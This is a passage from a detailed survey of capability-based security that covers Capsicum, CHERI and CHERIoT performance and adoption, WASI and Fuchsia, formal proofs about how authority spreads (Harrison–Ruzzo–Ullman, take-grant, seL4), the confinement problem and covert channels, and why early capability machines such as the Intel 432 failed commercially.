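| Linux, SELinux | 200 | Read all of /etc; interfere with other sandboxes |
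| Mac OS X, central rules (Seatbelt) | 560 | Use broad rights, including access to font directories |
| FreeBSD, Capsicum | 100 | Use the descriptors it held |

Capsicum's developers made this comparison, and Chromium suited them well because Google had already divided the browser into processes that pass each other descriptors. Most of the work was done before the developers began. They called the difficulty of dividing programs the largest problem with Capsicum and similar methods.

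Watson and colleagues also acknowledged that Capsicum gives administrators no separate policy to search, which is a disadvantage compared with SELinux. The advantage is that Capsicum's rules are part of each program's code, so they cannot become inconsistent with it. The researchers therefore thought the two systems could complement each other.

### CHERI pointers and an out-of-bounds write

Capsicum limits what a process can reach outside its own memory, while CHERI limits what code can reach within that memory. The University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International began CHERI in 2010. Programs in C and C++ refer to memory through pointers, which are normally plain numbers, and a bug can make a pointer refer to the wrong place. CHERI extends the processor to replace these numbers with capabilities.

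On Morello, Arm's prototype CHERI processor, a pointer has 128 bits instead of the usual 64. It contains an address, the bounds of the memory it may reach, and permissions such as reading and writing. An additional bit, which programs cannot write directly, records whether the pointer is a valid capability. This is a modern version of the tagged memory that Saltzer and Schroeder described. A program can narrow a pointer's bounds, but any attempt to widen them makes the pointer invalid (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding the Security Impact of CHERI on the Operating System Kernel*).

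Suppose a program reserves 16 bytes for a user's name, at addresses 4096 to 4111. Address 4112 holds a value that records whether the user is an administrator. An attacker sends a 17-byte name, and the program copies it without checking the length.

- On an ordinary processor, the last byte goes into address 4112, and the attacker may become an administrator.
- On a CHERI processor, the memory allocator has returned a pointer whose bounds are 4096 to 4111. The first 16 writes succeed. The processor refuses the last one before it changes any memory and alerts the operating system, which normally stops the program.

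The attacker cannot get around this by overwriting the pointer with one that has wider bounds, because writing ordinary data over a pointer clears its validity bit. But the attacker can still crash the program, which may be dangerous if the program controls a vehicle.

CHERI does not reduce a program's authority over files. A program that has all of its user's authority on an ordinary system still has it after being recompiled for CHERI. Hardy's compiler would still overwrite the billing records, because it can do so without exceeding the bounds of any pointer.

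### A call between compartments

CHERI can also divide a program into compartments, each with its own code, data and capabilities. CHERIoT, a version for small connected devices that Microsoft originally developed, relies heavily on them. The device with a parser and a store could work as follows on CHERIoT:

1. The device's startup code gives the parser a sealed capability for the store's "add record" function. The parser can use it to call the function, but cannot alter it, read the store's memory through it or jump to any other part of the store's code.
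2. The parser makes a pointer that covers only the new record and allows only reading. It passes this pointer to the function.
3. A small trusted routine unseals the capability, hides the parser's other data, and starts the function with the store's own capabilities.
4. The store copies the record and returns. The trusted routine then restores the parser's capabilities and removes the store's.

The parser can mark its pointer so that the store cannot keep it after the call. KeyKOS offered this protection only if the caller inserted an intermediate object and destroyed it afterwards. As on seL4, the store's code still determines how much harm the parser can do with the requests it is allowed to make.

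Arm (2022) claimed that CHERI compartments would be orders of magnitude faster than isolation through separate processes. In the early benchmarks it cited, communication overhead fell by up to 90%, which is at most a tenfold improvement.

### How many past bugs CHERI would have stopped

Bounds stop a program from using memory next to an object, but not from using an old pointer after it has freed the object and reused the memory. Preventing this bug, called use-after-free, requires revocation, in which the system keeps freed memory out of use while it finds and invalidates old pointers. Protection against these bugs is called temporal safety, and whether a system has it greatly affects the results.

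| Vulnerabilities examined | Stopped without temporal safety | Stopped with temporal safety |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safety bugs reported to Microsoft in 2019 | about 43% | almost 70% |
| 439 bugs of all kinds in the Linux and FreeBSD kernels | 35% | 61% |
| Linux driver bugs from an earlier study of the Rust language | 38% | 70% |

Microsoft's *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA* (2020) assessed the first group, and Microsoft's *An armful of CHERIs* (2022) gave the percentages, which assume other existing defences are also in place. According to Arm, Microsoft counted a bug as stopped if customers would no longer have needed a security update. Li and colleagues analysed the other two groups, and at least two people examined each bug.

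These figures are judgements about old bugs, not results of tests against attackers. The higher ones assume revocation, which finds and disables pointers to freed memory. Li and colleagues report that CheriBSD, the version of FreeBSD for CHERI, has no revocation in its kernel, so 35% is the better guide to what a CHERI kernel would prevent now. A kernel allocates and frees memory so often that searching for old pointers may slow it too much. The bugs CHERI stops include the most serious ones, which let an attacker read or change the kernel's memory.

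UKRI (2025), the British research funder that sponsored Morello, claimed that recompiling software for CHERI would mitigate 100% of past memory-safety vulnerabilities. The analyses UKRI cited found rates between 70% and 100%, depending on the software.

Li and colleagues estimate that Rust, a memory-safe language, would have stopped 84% of the driver bugs. But using Rust means rewriting the code, while converting FreeBSD's kernel to use CHERI pointers throughout took seven months. Filardo, Laurie and colleagues (2024), who include several of CHERI's developers, therefore think CHERI may be the fastest way to spread memory safety.

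### What CHERI costs on Morello

CHERI's overhead comes mainly from its larger pointers, which take up more space in the processor's fast memory. Estimates of this overhead vary widely.

In *Early performance results from the prototype Morello microarchitecture* (2023), Watson, Clarke and colleagues found that programs in a standard set of benchmarks took an average of 14.97% longer to run with capabilities. Arm had built Morello in a year by adapting an existing processor, and two changes to the design reduced the overhead to 5.70%. The researchers ran the design on reprogrammable chips instead of the finished board and adjusted the software to avoid some of Morello's weaknesses. They estimated that a well-optimised processor would have an overhead of 1.8% to 3.0%, but warned against using measurements from Morello to predict the speed of later products.

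Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues (2026) ran their tests on the board itself in *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?*. The average overhead was 5% for Redis, an in-memory database, and 53% for LevelDB, which looks up data by following long chains of pointers. LevelDB's overhead was still 48% when it had to read from disk. In a separate test of a queue shared by two threads, CHERI increased the time per operation by up to 858%, although the increase fell to 149% when more threads competed for the queue.

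The low estimates are for a processor that nobody had built, while the high measurements come from an unoptimised prototype. A company can reasonably expect a better chip to have less overhead than Morello, but it cannot assume an overhead of 3% for software that uses many pointers. Schmitz, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *TechReport*, still consider CHERI's performance understudied and have released a simulator to help researchers compare designs.

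Databases can also use a lower-overhead alternative, Arm's Memory Tagging Extension. It gives each pointer and each piece of memory one of 16 tags and checks that they match. Its average overhead on LevelDB was 7% in memory, and commercial servers already support it. However, a bad pointer can have the right tag by chance, and the extension does not give pointers exact bounds.

### How much software has to change

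Meignan--Masson and colleagues converted Redis, which has 281,000 lines, by adding 140 lines and removing 33. They converted SQLite, which has 404,000 lines, by adding 35 and removing 3. But they could not convert MySQL, because it depends on the cryptographic library OpenSSL and they knew of no version of OpenSSL for Morello's full CHERI mode.

*Biting the CHERI bullet* (Faily, 2025) reported similar problems from a British defence laboratory's study, in which 15 teams spent up to a year moving software to Morello. One team changed or added only 49 lines to move a library of more than 216,000 lines. Yet the few lines that needed changing could take a long time to find. Some build tools, for instance, misidentified the type of processor because pointers were an unexpected size. Teams also had trouble with missing libraries, outdated instructions and unstable software, and many could not find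 adequate guidance on compartments.

Faily therefore considered CHERI's promise of "minimal changes" open to dispute. The teams found that CHERI's tools caught memory bugs that other tools missed, so testing on Morello could improve software that would later run on ordinary processors. But few teams tested whether CHERI had made their products more secure.

### CHERI in 2026

CHERIoT has moved closest to ordinary products. The project released version 1.0 of its specification in November 2025, after almost a year without changes to the processor's instructions. The following March, CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026) announced the first chip to implement the specification, made for SCI Semiconductor and running at up to 250 MHz. The announcement's author co-founded the company. Unlike the CheriBSD kernel, CHERIoT protects against use-after-free bugs.

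RISC-V International, which maintains a processor standard that any manufacturer can use, is working on a common CHERI design called "Y". The CHERI Research Centre at Cambridge, which is helping to write it, still listed the work as under way in August 2026. CHERIoT plans to base version 2.0 on this design, so programs written for version 1.0 will need recompiling but not rewriting.

The CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026) found that most adoption consists of evaluations, prototypes and early pilots, and that hardware is progressing more slowly than software. It listed scarce production chips, incompatible tools, too few trained engineers and weak commercial demand among the obstacles. Finney's *CHERI Adoption Programme* (2026), which reports interim results from the same programme, named the availability of chips, including chips that can run Linux,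 as a leading obstacle.

Some of these problems reinforce each other. DSIT, a British government department, explains in *CHERI adoption and diffusion research* (2024) that hardware makers will not produce chips without software to run on them, and programmers will not write software for chips that do not exist. DSIT thought small embedded devices were the most likely to adopt CHERI first, because their processors are cheaper to design and they often have less old code. It thought early adoption in phones was unlikely, because CHERI would compete for space on the chip with features that customers notice.

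### WebAssembly and Fuchsia

WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs that can run in a browser or on a server. A WebAssembly program can affect the outside world only by calling functions that its host provides. The WebAssembly System Interface (WASI) standardises functions for using files and other resources. The host opens the directories that a program may use and gives the program capabilities to them at startup.

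Programmers can still compile much existing code for WASI, because its C library accepts ordinary file names and matches them to directories the program holds. This brings back part of the confused deputy problem. If a program holds one directory for its billing records and another for its user's files, a user may be able to name a file in the billing directory and have the library use that directory's capability.

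Google's Fuchsia, a new operating system that runs on some of the company's smart displays, goes further than Capsicum by using capabilities throughout. Each program can access only the files and services in its own set of directories. Programs can still open files by name within that set, which helps Fuchsia's developers reuse Unix software.

### The dispute over partial adoption

Purists object that a program that starts with its user's full authority is safe only after it gives that authority up. A malicious program will never call `cap_enter`, so the call protects users when an attacker exploits a legitimate program, but not when the program's author is malicious. Even tcpdump, a legitimate program, interprets the user's command and opens the capture device before it enters capability mode, and a bug in that code exposes everything the user can reach.

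Sandboxed programs can also keep more access than they need. FreeBSD's network configuration program, dhclient, already had a sandbox before it was converted to Capsicum. Watson and colleagues found that the sandboxed part could still alter its database of network addresses, send any message to the system log and use a powerful network socket. Capability mode blocked some uses of the socket, but the programmer had to find and restrict the remaining rights individually.

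Defenders of partial adoption can answer part of this objection without replacing Unix. A launcher can sandbox a program before any of the program's code runs and pass it only the file descriptors it needs. Seaborn's Plash, a shell for Linux, works this way, and Watson and colleagues began adapting the idea to Capsicum. Programs such as `cat` might then need almost no changes to run in a pipeline. But when the user gives `gzip` a list of file names, it still needs a trusted part to open the files, as `cp` does.

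Defenders also reply that most software can only use capabilities partially. CloudABI tested this claim by removing the parts of Unix that conflict with capabilities and building an environment from what remained. Although FreeBSD supported it, CloudABI's developers abandoned it in 2020 in favour of WASI because too few people were interested. By contrast, Watson and colleagues needed only about 100 extra lines of code to add Capsicum to the FreeBSD version of Chromium, which previously had no sandbox.

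This reply justifies partial adoption as an improvement, but not treating a converted program as if it ran on a pure capability system. Faily found that CHERI's tools kept some insecure settings by default so that old code would keep working, and warned that this could give users a false sense of security. He recommended removing those settings, even though programmers would have to change more code. Makers of new embedded devices have less reason to accept this compromise. CHERIoT's operating system was designed from scratch, and a manufacturer can decide what each compartment may access before any of its code runs.

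## Formal models and proofs of how authority spreads

Before any code runs, a manufacturer can decide what each compartment of a device may access, but that decision does little to limit access if programs can later pass theirs on to others. Critics of capabilities doubt that anyone can predict where a capability will end up, while defenders reply that it can travel only along existing references. Proofs published since 1976 show that predictability depends mainly on the rules for passing on rights, and much less on whether a system stores those rights in access lists or capability lists.

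### The safety question

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, added precise rules of change to the access matrix. Each system in their model has a fixed set of commands. A command checks that certain rights are present in certain cells, and if they are, it carries out a fixed list of steps. A step can add or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or resource. For example, this command lets the owner of a file give someone else the right to read it:

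```
confer_read(owner, friend, file):
    if (owner, file) contains own:
        add read to (friend, file)
```

Before sharing a file, an owner wants to know whether the right to read it could later reach someone who should not have it. Harrison and colleagues therefore asked whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given matrix, can add a given right to a cell that did not contain it. If no sequence can, the matrix is "safe" for that right. The owner could always give the right away herself, so an analyst first removes her and anyone else she trusts from the matrix.

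Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system. Their proof uses the Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer with a head that moves one cell at a time along an endless tape. Each cell holds one symbol. At each move, the machine's current state and the symbol under the head determine which symbol it writes, which state it enters and whether the head moves left or right. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can tell, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever reach its final state.

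The proof represents each tape cell as a subject and gives each subject the "own" right to the next one, which keeps the cells in order. A subject's rights to itself record the symbol in its cell and, if the head is there, the machine's state. Each possible move becomes a command. Suppose that when the machine reads X in state q, it must write Y, enter state p and move left. The command checks for q and X, deletes them, adds Y, and gives p to the subject on the left.

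| Rights each subject has to itself | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | W | X, q | Y | Z, end |
| After the move | W, p | Y | Y | Z, end |

The right "end" marks the last cell used so far. When the head moves past it, the command creates a new subject to extend the tape. At most one command can apply at any time, so the matrix follows the machine exactly, and the right that stands for the final state appears only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that decided safety for every system could therefore also decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do.

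Harrison and colleagues cautioned that, despite this result, safety may still be provable for a particular system or class of systems. Similarly, no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, yet designers of programming languages prove that their own grammars are unambiguous. Harrison and colleagues gave an algorithm that decides safety for systems whose commands each carry out a single step, but they considered such systems unrealistic, since even creating a file and becoming its owner takes two steps. An algorithm can also decide safety for systems that never create subjects or resources, although it may take impractically long.

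Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found two errors in the 1976 paper, neither of which affects the main theorem. One is in the proof about single-step commands, which ignored commands that delete rights. Those commands matter because the 1976 paper counts a right as leaked if a command adds it to a cell that lacked it immediately beforehand, so deleting a right and then restoring it counts as a leak. Tripunitara and Li repaired the proof. They also argued that it is more sensible to ask whether a right can reach a cell that lacked it at the start, and showed that no algorithm can answer this question for every system either.

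The theorem applies to the matrix itself, so it gives neither access lists nor capabilities an advantage. An administrator who uses access lists faces the same problem if the rules for editing the lists are complicated enough.

### Take and grant

Researchers responded by looking for specific rules under which the question has a practical answer. *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) presents the best-known result, the take-grant model, as a reaction to the 1976 theorem. The model represents a system as a graph in which each node is either a subject, which can act, or a passive resource. An arrow labeled "read" from Alice to a file means that Alice may read the file. Two special rights, take and grant, control how other rights move.

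| Rule | What Alice needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Take | The take right over a node that has some right to a file | Alice gains the same right to the file |
| Grant | The grant right over a node, and some right to a file | The node gains the same right to the file |
| Create | Nothing | Alice makes a new node and has whatever rights over it she chooses |
| Remove | Some right to a file | Alice loses that right |

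Suppose Bob may read a payroll file and Alice has the grant right over Bob. The grant right lets Alice give rights to Bob, and it seems to offer no way for her to get any from him. But if they cooperate, a sequence that Snyder describes lets her read the file:

1. Alice creates a folder and has the take and grant rights over it.
2. Alice grants Bob the grant right over the folder.
3. Bob grants the folder the right to read the payroll file.
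4. Alice takes that right from the folder.

The direction of a take or grant arrow between two subjects therefore makes no difference if both cooperate. In *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System*, Bishop calls a group of subjects connected by such arrows an island. Any right that one member has can reach all the others.

Arrows to passive resources are more restrictive, because a resource cannot help move rights. Suppose no arrow connects Alice and Bob, but each has one right over an existing folder. The graph has four nodes: Alice, Bob, the folder and the payroll file, which only Bob may read.

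| Alice's right over the folder | Bob's right over the folder | Can Alice gain the right to read the payroll file? | Can its contents reach her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take | Grant | Yes | Yes |
| Grant | Grant | No | No |
| Read | Write | No | Yes |

If Alice has the take right over the folder and Bob has the grant right over it, Bob can put the right to read the file into the folder, and Alice can take it out. If both have only the grant right, they can put rights into the folder but cannot take any out. They cannot acquire the take right, because no rule gives anyone a right over an existing node unless some node already has that right over it. An analyst can therefore show, without trying any sequence of actions, that none will pass the read right to Alice.

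The general theorem works in the same way. A subject such as Alice can gain a right to a resource if and only if three conditions hold:

- Some node already has the right.
- Some subject either is that node or can reach it by following take arrows forwards.
- Alice is in the same island as that subject, or a series of islands and bridges connects them.

A bridge is a path through passive resources that lets rights pass from one island to another. It can consist of take arrows that all point the same way, or of take arrows leading inwards from one or both ends to a single grant arrow, which can point in either direction. Alice's take arrow to the folder and Bob's grant arrow to it form a bridge, but two grant arrows to the folder would not.

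An algorithm can check these conditions in linear time (proportional to the number of nodes and arrows), even though subjects can create as many new nodes as they like. The take-grant model avoids the 1976 theorem by fixing the rules, without limiting the size of the system.

The theorem assumes that every subject will help spread the right, which is too pessimistic if some are trustworthy. Snyder therefore asked when Alice can steal a right, meaning she gains it without any original holder granting it to anyone. She can steal it only if she can gain the take right over one of the holders. Nobody has the take right over Bob in the examples above, so Alice cannot read the payroll file unless Bob grants the right. Snyder also showed how to find the smallest number of subjects who must act for a right to spread, which is two in these examples. A reviewer can use this to work out whose honesty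 protects a file.

The take-grant rules are much simpler than those of most real systems. Bishop's doctoral thesis, *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, concluded that the model needs extensions before it can help find security flaws in existing systems.

### Rights and information

If Alice may read the folder and Bob may write to it, she can never gain the right to read the payroll file, but Bob can still copy the file's contents into the folder. Miller and colleagues relied on this distinction in their reply to Boebert, when they let data but not capabilities cross between security levels.

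Bishop models these flows with additional rules. If Alice may read the folder and Bob may write to it, one rule adds a dashed arrow showing that information can pass from Bob to Alice. Another rule extends the arrow to whatever Bob can read. Dashed arrows are not rights, so nobody can take or grant them. Information can flow along every path that rights can, as well as others. Bishop proves that an algorithm can also determine in linear time whether information can reach a given subject.

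### The confinement problem

Bishop's dashed arrows show only the flows that follow from recorded rights. Lampson had already pointed out in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) that programs can communicate in other ways. He imagined a customer who gives private data to a service written by someone else, as in the example of the tax program and the KeyKOS factory. The confinement problem is to ensure that the service cannot pass the data to the service's owner. Lampson noted that a leak, unlike a wrong answer, usually leaves the customer no evidence.

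The simplest leaks involve storage. The service can store the data until its owner next calls it, write the data to a file the owner can read, or send the owner a message. It can also use channels that exist for another purpose. For example, the owner has to see the bill, and the service can encode a few bits of the data in the amount.

Even permission to read a file may be enough for a service to leak data to its owner. Suppose the system refuses to open a file for writing while another program has it open for reading. The service opens the file to signal a 1 and closes it to signal a 0. The owner's program tries to open the file for writing and learns the bit from whether the attempt succeeds. The two programs can use two more files to signal when each bit is ready and when it has arrived.

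Lampson used the term covert channel for a channel not intended to carry information, such as a service's effect on the speed of the machine. The service can signal another program by alternating between heavy and light work while that program measures its own speed. Other activity on the machine makes the signal unreliable, but the service can compensate with an error-correcting code.

A confined program that calls no other program, including the operating system, cannot leak data through calls, but it can do little. Lampson proposed letting a confined program call trusted programs, and requiring any untrusted program it calls to be confined too. The operating system must block every storage channel. The customer must determine in advance what goes into the remaining channels, for example by calculating the bill from a published price list. To hide the program's effect on the machine, the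 operating system might have to slow the program down or generate unnecessary disk activity. Because this could waste computing resources, Lampson suggested that some customers might accept leakage at a limited rate.

*Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes covert channels as typically a side effect of trusted software that is working properly, so removing bugs from the operating system does not eliminate them.

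### Proofs about EROS and an early model of seL4

In 2000, Jonathan Shapiro and Sam Weber addressed part of the confinement problem with a formal proof about EROS. When EROS creates a program, its constructor checks the capabilities the program will start with. They proved that if these capabilities pass the check, the program stays confined whatever it does afterwards. Shapiro (2005) wrote in a mailing-list message, *Re*, that the system can compute whether a new subsystem will be confined when it creates the subsystem. The 1976 theorem does not rule this out, because EROS has its own fixed rules for passing capabilities.

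According to lecture notes by Heiser (2002), EROS also has "weak" capabilities, which give read-only access to a whole structure, much as KeyKOS's sensory keys did. The constructor therefore does not have to examine everything inside such a structure.

In 2008, Dhammika Elkaduwe, Gerwin Klein and Kevin Elphinstone published a similar proof about a simplified model of seL4 and checked the proof with the proof assistant Isabelle. An seL4 program needs the Grant right to send a capability through an endpoint. The proof treats every Grant connection as if it worked in both directions and puts all the connected programs into one group. It shows that no group can gain a right from outside, however the programs behave.

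Sewell, Winwood and colleagues point out in *seL4 Enforces Integrity* that neither proof was formally linked to the kernel's code, so a programming error could have let a program break rules that were sound in the model. Two of their own attempts to show that seL4 follows the take-grant rules had also failed. A single seL4 operation corresponds to several take-grant steps, and capabilities could move or disappear between them.

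### Integrity and authority confinement in seL4

Sewell and colleagues succeeded in 2011 with a different method. The system's designer gives each component a label and draws up a policy that lists the rights each label may have over the others. A running system may contain hundreds of thousands of capabilities, but its policy may need only a few labels. The policy has to include every right that exists in the system at the start, and it may include others. Two theorems then hold for each request that a component makes to the kernel:

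- **Integrity.** The request changes only what the policy lets that component change.
- **Authority confinement.** If every right in the system was within the policy before the request, every right is still within it afterwards.

Let A(s) be the set of rights that exist between labels in state s, and P the set that the policy allows. If s′ is the state after the request, authority confinement means that

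A(s) ⊆ P implies A(s′) ⊆ P.

Because this holds for every request, it also holds for any sequence of requests. Here "authority" means the rights the kernel records, so the theorem limits what Miller and Shapiro call permissions.

In the device with a driver, a parser and a store, the theorems would guarantee that an attacker who controls the parser cannot write to the input buffer or gain a capability to the network card. Nobody would need to read the parser's code to be sure of this, but someone would still have to check the store's code, which the theorems do not cover.

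The policy must give the component making the request full control over itself and over no other component. It must also allow that component to send any message that a hardware interrupt might trigger, because an interrupt can arrive while the component is running.

The most restrictive condition is that if one component can use the Grant right to send capabilities to another, the two must have the same label. The theorems then provide no protection between them. If their labels differed, the sender could give the receiver a right that the policy does not list. The sender could also later remove that capability from the receiver's capability space, which is a form of control over the receiver. Components that distrust each other can therefore exchange data but not capabilities. This rules out what Miller calls introduction, the main way object-capability programs cooperate, except between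 parts of the same component.

The 2011 version of seL4 had a fast way to call a service and wait for its reply, but this gave the caller so much control over the service that the two had to share a label. Sewell and colleagues reported that a replacement was planned.

Some components need more power than these conditions allow. Sewell and colleagues describe a device that connects one terminal to either of two networks with different security classifications. Its router is a complete Linux system, too large to verify. When the user switches networks, a small manager destroys the router, starts a new one and connects it to the other network. The manager has access to both networks, so the theorems do not apply while it is running. Engineers have to verify its code separately and write a new policy for the connections it makes. The theorems then apply to the new router, even if an attacker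 controls it.

### How the proofs reach the code

Sewell and colleagues did not reason about seL4's C code directly. They worked with an abstract specification, a mathematical description of what the kernel does in response to each request. In 2009, Klein and colleagues had proved that the C code refines this specification, meaning that everything the code can do is something the specification allows:

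behaviours(C code) ⊆ behaviours(specification).

If the specification never breaks the integrity rule, the code can't break it either. The refinement proof took about 25 person-years. The two new theorems, which built on it, took about 10 person-months, and Sewell and colleagues found nothing in the kernel that violated integrity. An earlier proof had uncovered a few violations in the specification. They involved rights that made little sense, such as read-only access to a thread, and the developers removed them.

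Secrecy is harder to carry over from a specification to code. If a specification allows the kernel to return either 0 or 1, code that always returns 0 follows it, but so does code that returns one bit of another program's secret. The next proof therefore required the developers to remove from the specification every such choice that a program could observe, which took about 23 person-months.

### Information flow in seL4

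In 2013, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved that the seL4 kernel's 8,830 lines of C can enforce a policy on information flow. The system is divided into partitions, and the policy states which partitions may send information to which others. The proof assumes that every program is malicious after startup, that the programs work together, and that they have full information about the system's code but not about the private contents of other partitions. The theorem limits what information they can obtain about those contents.

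The theorem compares two runs of the system. Choose a partition p and a number of steps n, and let S contain p and every partition that the policy allows to influence p, directly or through others, during those steps. Then take two possible states, s and t, that are identical for the scheduler and for every partition in S but may differ everywhere else. If s′ and t′ are the states after n steps, the theorem is:

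s and t agree on S and the scheduler ⇒ s′ and t′ agree on p.

Suppose partition 1 may send information to partition 2 but not receive any from it, and partition 2 contains a password. If the system runs twice with only the password changed, the contents of partition 1 will be identical in both runs. The programs in partition 1 therefore cannot work out the password from anything they store or receive.

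The theorem confirms that a real capability kernel can enforce the kind of one-way rule that Boebert thought capabilities alone could not enforce. But the design must be rigid and, as in the 2011 proof, no capabilities may pass between partitions. One-way communication has to use shared memory or notifications, because a call that waits for the receiver also leaks information about it to the sender. Partitions run on a fixed schedule, so none can send a signal by taking another's turn. Within a partition, programs can still create objects, pass capabilities and revoke them, and a partition can contain a whole Linux system.

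Murray and colleagues also discovered leaks that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. The kernel destroys an object when someone deletes the last capability to it, so a partition that deletes its own capability may learn whether another partition still has one. To prevent this, the startup program must copy every capability that crosses between partitions into a table that nobody can use. As a result, nobody can remove a channel between partitions while the system is running. The way seL4 delivers hardware interrupts could also leak information, so the theorem allows only the timer's interrupt. Device drivers must therefore keep checking whether their device needs attention.

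### What the information-flow proof leaves out

Some of the assumptions come from the 2009 refinement proof, and others are specific to information flow.

| Assumed or left out | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| The compiler and linker | They could turn correct C into faulty machine code |
| 450 lines of assembly code and the kernel's startup code | An error could break the rules on which the proof depends |
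| The hardware | A processor register that the kernel does not know about could carry data from one partition to the next |
| Devices that write directly to memory | A device could bypass the kernel, so the proof assumes that this feature is off |
| The initial configuration | The startup program could give a partition a capability that it should not have |
| Timing | A partition could learn a secret by measuring how long something takes |

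Murray and colleagues thought that further proofs could remove many of these assumptions, including those about the compiler, the assembly code and the configuration. Timing is harder to address. The kernel ignores interrupts during most of a system call, so a partition that makes a call just before its turn ends can delay the next partition and send a message through the length of the delay. Partitions also share the processor's caches, so one partition's use of memory affects how fast another runs.

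The kernel could refuse calls near the end of a turn, and it could clear the caches between turns or divide them among partitions. Each measure reduces performance, and Murray and colleagues left the choice to whoever deploys the system. They doubted that anyone could eliminate timing channels completely on ordinary modern hardware and recommended reducing how fast the channels could leak data, much as Lampson had suggested 40 years earlier.

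The 2013 proof applied to single-processor systems on ARMv6 or ARMv7 hardware. Proofcraft's 2026 proofs extended verification to newer hardware and features, but each covers only a particular processor type and set of kernel options. The problems fixed in version 17.0.0 were all outside the scope of the proofs, so a manufacturer needs to check which theorems apply to the exact version and configuration it plans to ship.

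## Why capability machines and operating systems lost the market

Long before Klein and colleagues verified seL4 in 2009, Plessey, IBM and Intel sold hardware with built-in capabilities, and Tymshare put KeyKOS into production on a mainframe. Yet Unix and Windows came to dominate. Anyone who wants to try capabilities again needs to know why the earlier systems lost, because a new design would probably fail too if capabilities are inherently slow or unmanageable, but might not if Intel and the others simply built poor products.

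### The first capability machines

Levy's *Capability-Based Computer Systems* (1984) surveyed the first two decades of capability system designs. He dates some systems by when they were designed and others by when they were introduced.

| System | Date | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Dennis and Van Horn's supervisor, MIT | 1966 | The concept of a capability, in a design that existed only on paper |
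| System 250, Plessey | 1969 | The first capability computer that customers could buy |
| CAP, University of Cambridge | 1970 | The first successful capability hardware from a university |
| Hydra, Carnegie-Mellon University | 1971 | Capabilities for objects of many kinds, including kinds that users defined |
| System/38, IBM | 1978 | Capabilities in a major commercial product, protected by tag bits |
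| iAPX 432, Intel | 1981 | A microprocessor that treated everything as an object and did much of the operating system's work in hardware |

The early designers were mainly concerned with memory. On a conventional computer, the operating system gave each process a table of the memory segments it could use, and every procedure in the program could use all of them. Levy's opening chapter, *Capability- and Object-Based System Concepts*, describes a simplified capability machine that works differently:

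1. The program copies a capability from its list into one of a few special registers. Any program may do this, but the hardware accepts only a valid capability.
2. An instruction specifies one of these registers and a position within the segment.
3. The hardware uses the identifier in the capability to find the segment.
4. It checks that the capability permits the operation and that the position is inside the segment, and then reads or writes the memory.

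Each procedure can have its own capability list, so a faulty one can damage only the segments it has capabilities for. Most designs kept each segment's location in a central table, which let the system move a segment without finding every capability for it.

A Plessey capability identified a segment by its 16-bit position in the central table, so memory could hold at most 65,536 segments at a time, and a full table took up about 589 kilobytes. The system eventually had to reuse the numbers of deleted segments, and anyone who still had an old capability could then reach the new segment. Hydra avoided this with 64-bit identifiers that it never reused. At 100,000 new objects a second, they would last more than five million years. But with identifiers this long, Hydra had to search for each object, while the Plessey machine could go straight to the right table entry.

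Despite these costs, Levy concluded in the book's last chapter, *Issues in Capability-Based Architectures*, that capabilities had "probably no inherent performance disadvantages" compared with ordinary virtual memory. Conventional computers also looked up addresses in tables, and both kinds of machine could cache recent results. He worried mainly about complexity, because designers could easily make mistakes in such elaborate hardware and a badly chosen feature would be hard to change later.

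### What slowed the Intel 432

Intel began work on the 432 in 1975, hoping to put a system much like Hydra on a few chips. Designing the chips took more than 100 person-years, according to Levy's chapter *The Intel iAPX 432*. *The Complex History of Intel i960 RISC* (2023) recounts that Intel delivered the processor years late and that it was much slower than its competitors. It was even slower than the 8086, which Intel had designed as a stopgap. By 1983, universities and customers had just over 100 systems between them.

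The 432 applied least authority to every procedure call. For each call, the processor set up a "context", an object containing the capabilities the procedure could use. It did this even if the caller belonged to the same module and could already use much the same objects. A call took 300 microseconds on early prototypes and just under 100 on a later version. Reading a single byte could require four memory accesses (one for the capability, two for tables and one for the byte), although small caches often made some unnecessary.

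In *Instruction Sets and Beyond* (1985), Colwell, Hitchcock and colleagues cited published tests in which the 432 took 10 to 20 times as long as the VAX 11/780, a minicomputer, to run small programs. They used Intel's simulator to find out what was taking the time. In a 1988 study, Colwell, Gehringer and Jensen tried to separate the performance lost to the 432's object design from that lost to other decisions. Smotherman's *Intel 432 (1975-1985)* summarises their estimates.

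| Cause | Estimated cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A compiler that did almost no optimisation | 25–35% of throughput | 1988 study, in Smotherman |
| Weaknesses in the instruction set | 5–10% of throughput | 1988 study, in Smotherman |
| Waiting for memory | 25–40% of the processor's time | Colwell and colleagues |
| Protected contexts for calls that did not need them | One benchmark, Dhrystone, would run 20% faster without them | Colwell and colleagues |
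| Waiting for the instruction decoder | 3% of the processor's time | Colwell and colleagues |
| The 432's style of object orientation, once the other faults are corrected | Two to three times slower | 1988 study, in Smotherman |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some delays twice. For example, the compiler made the processor change contexts unnecessarily, which also increased the number of memory accesses.

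The processor waited for memory so often for reasons that had little to do with capabilities. It had no data cache and no registers where programs could keep values they were using. It sent addresses and data through the same 16 pins, and Intel's standard development system connected it to memory over a slow bus. The only constants an instruction could contain were 0 and 1, so a program that needed to add 7 had to fetch the 7 from memory.

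In online posts from 1995, which Smotherman reproduces, Colwell concluded from this work that the 432 was slow because "it got some basic things wrong" and not because it was object-oriented. The last row of the table makes that hard to accept in full. The bad compiler's 35% loss of throughput made programs take about one and a half times as long, which is a smaller slowdown than the remaining factor of two to three.

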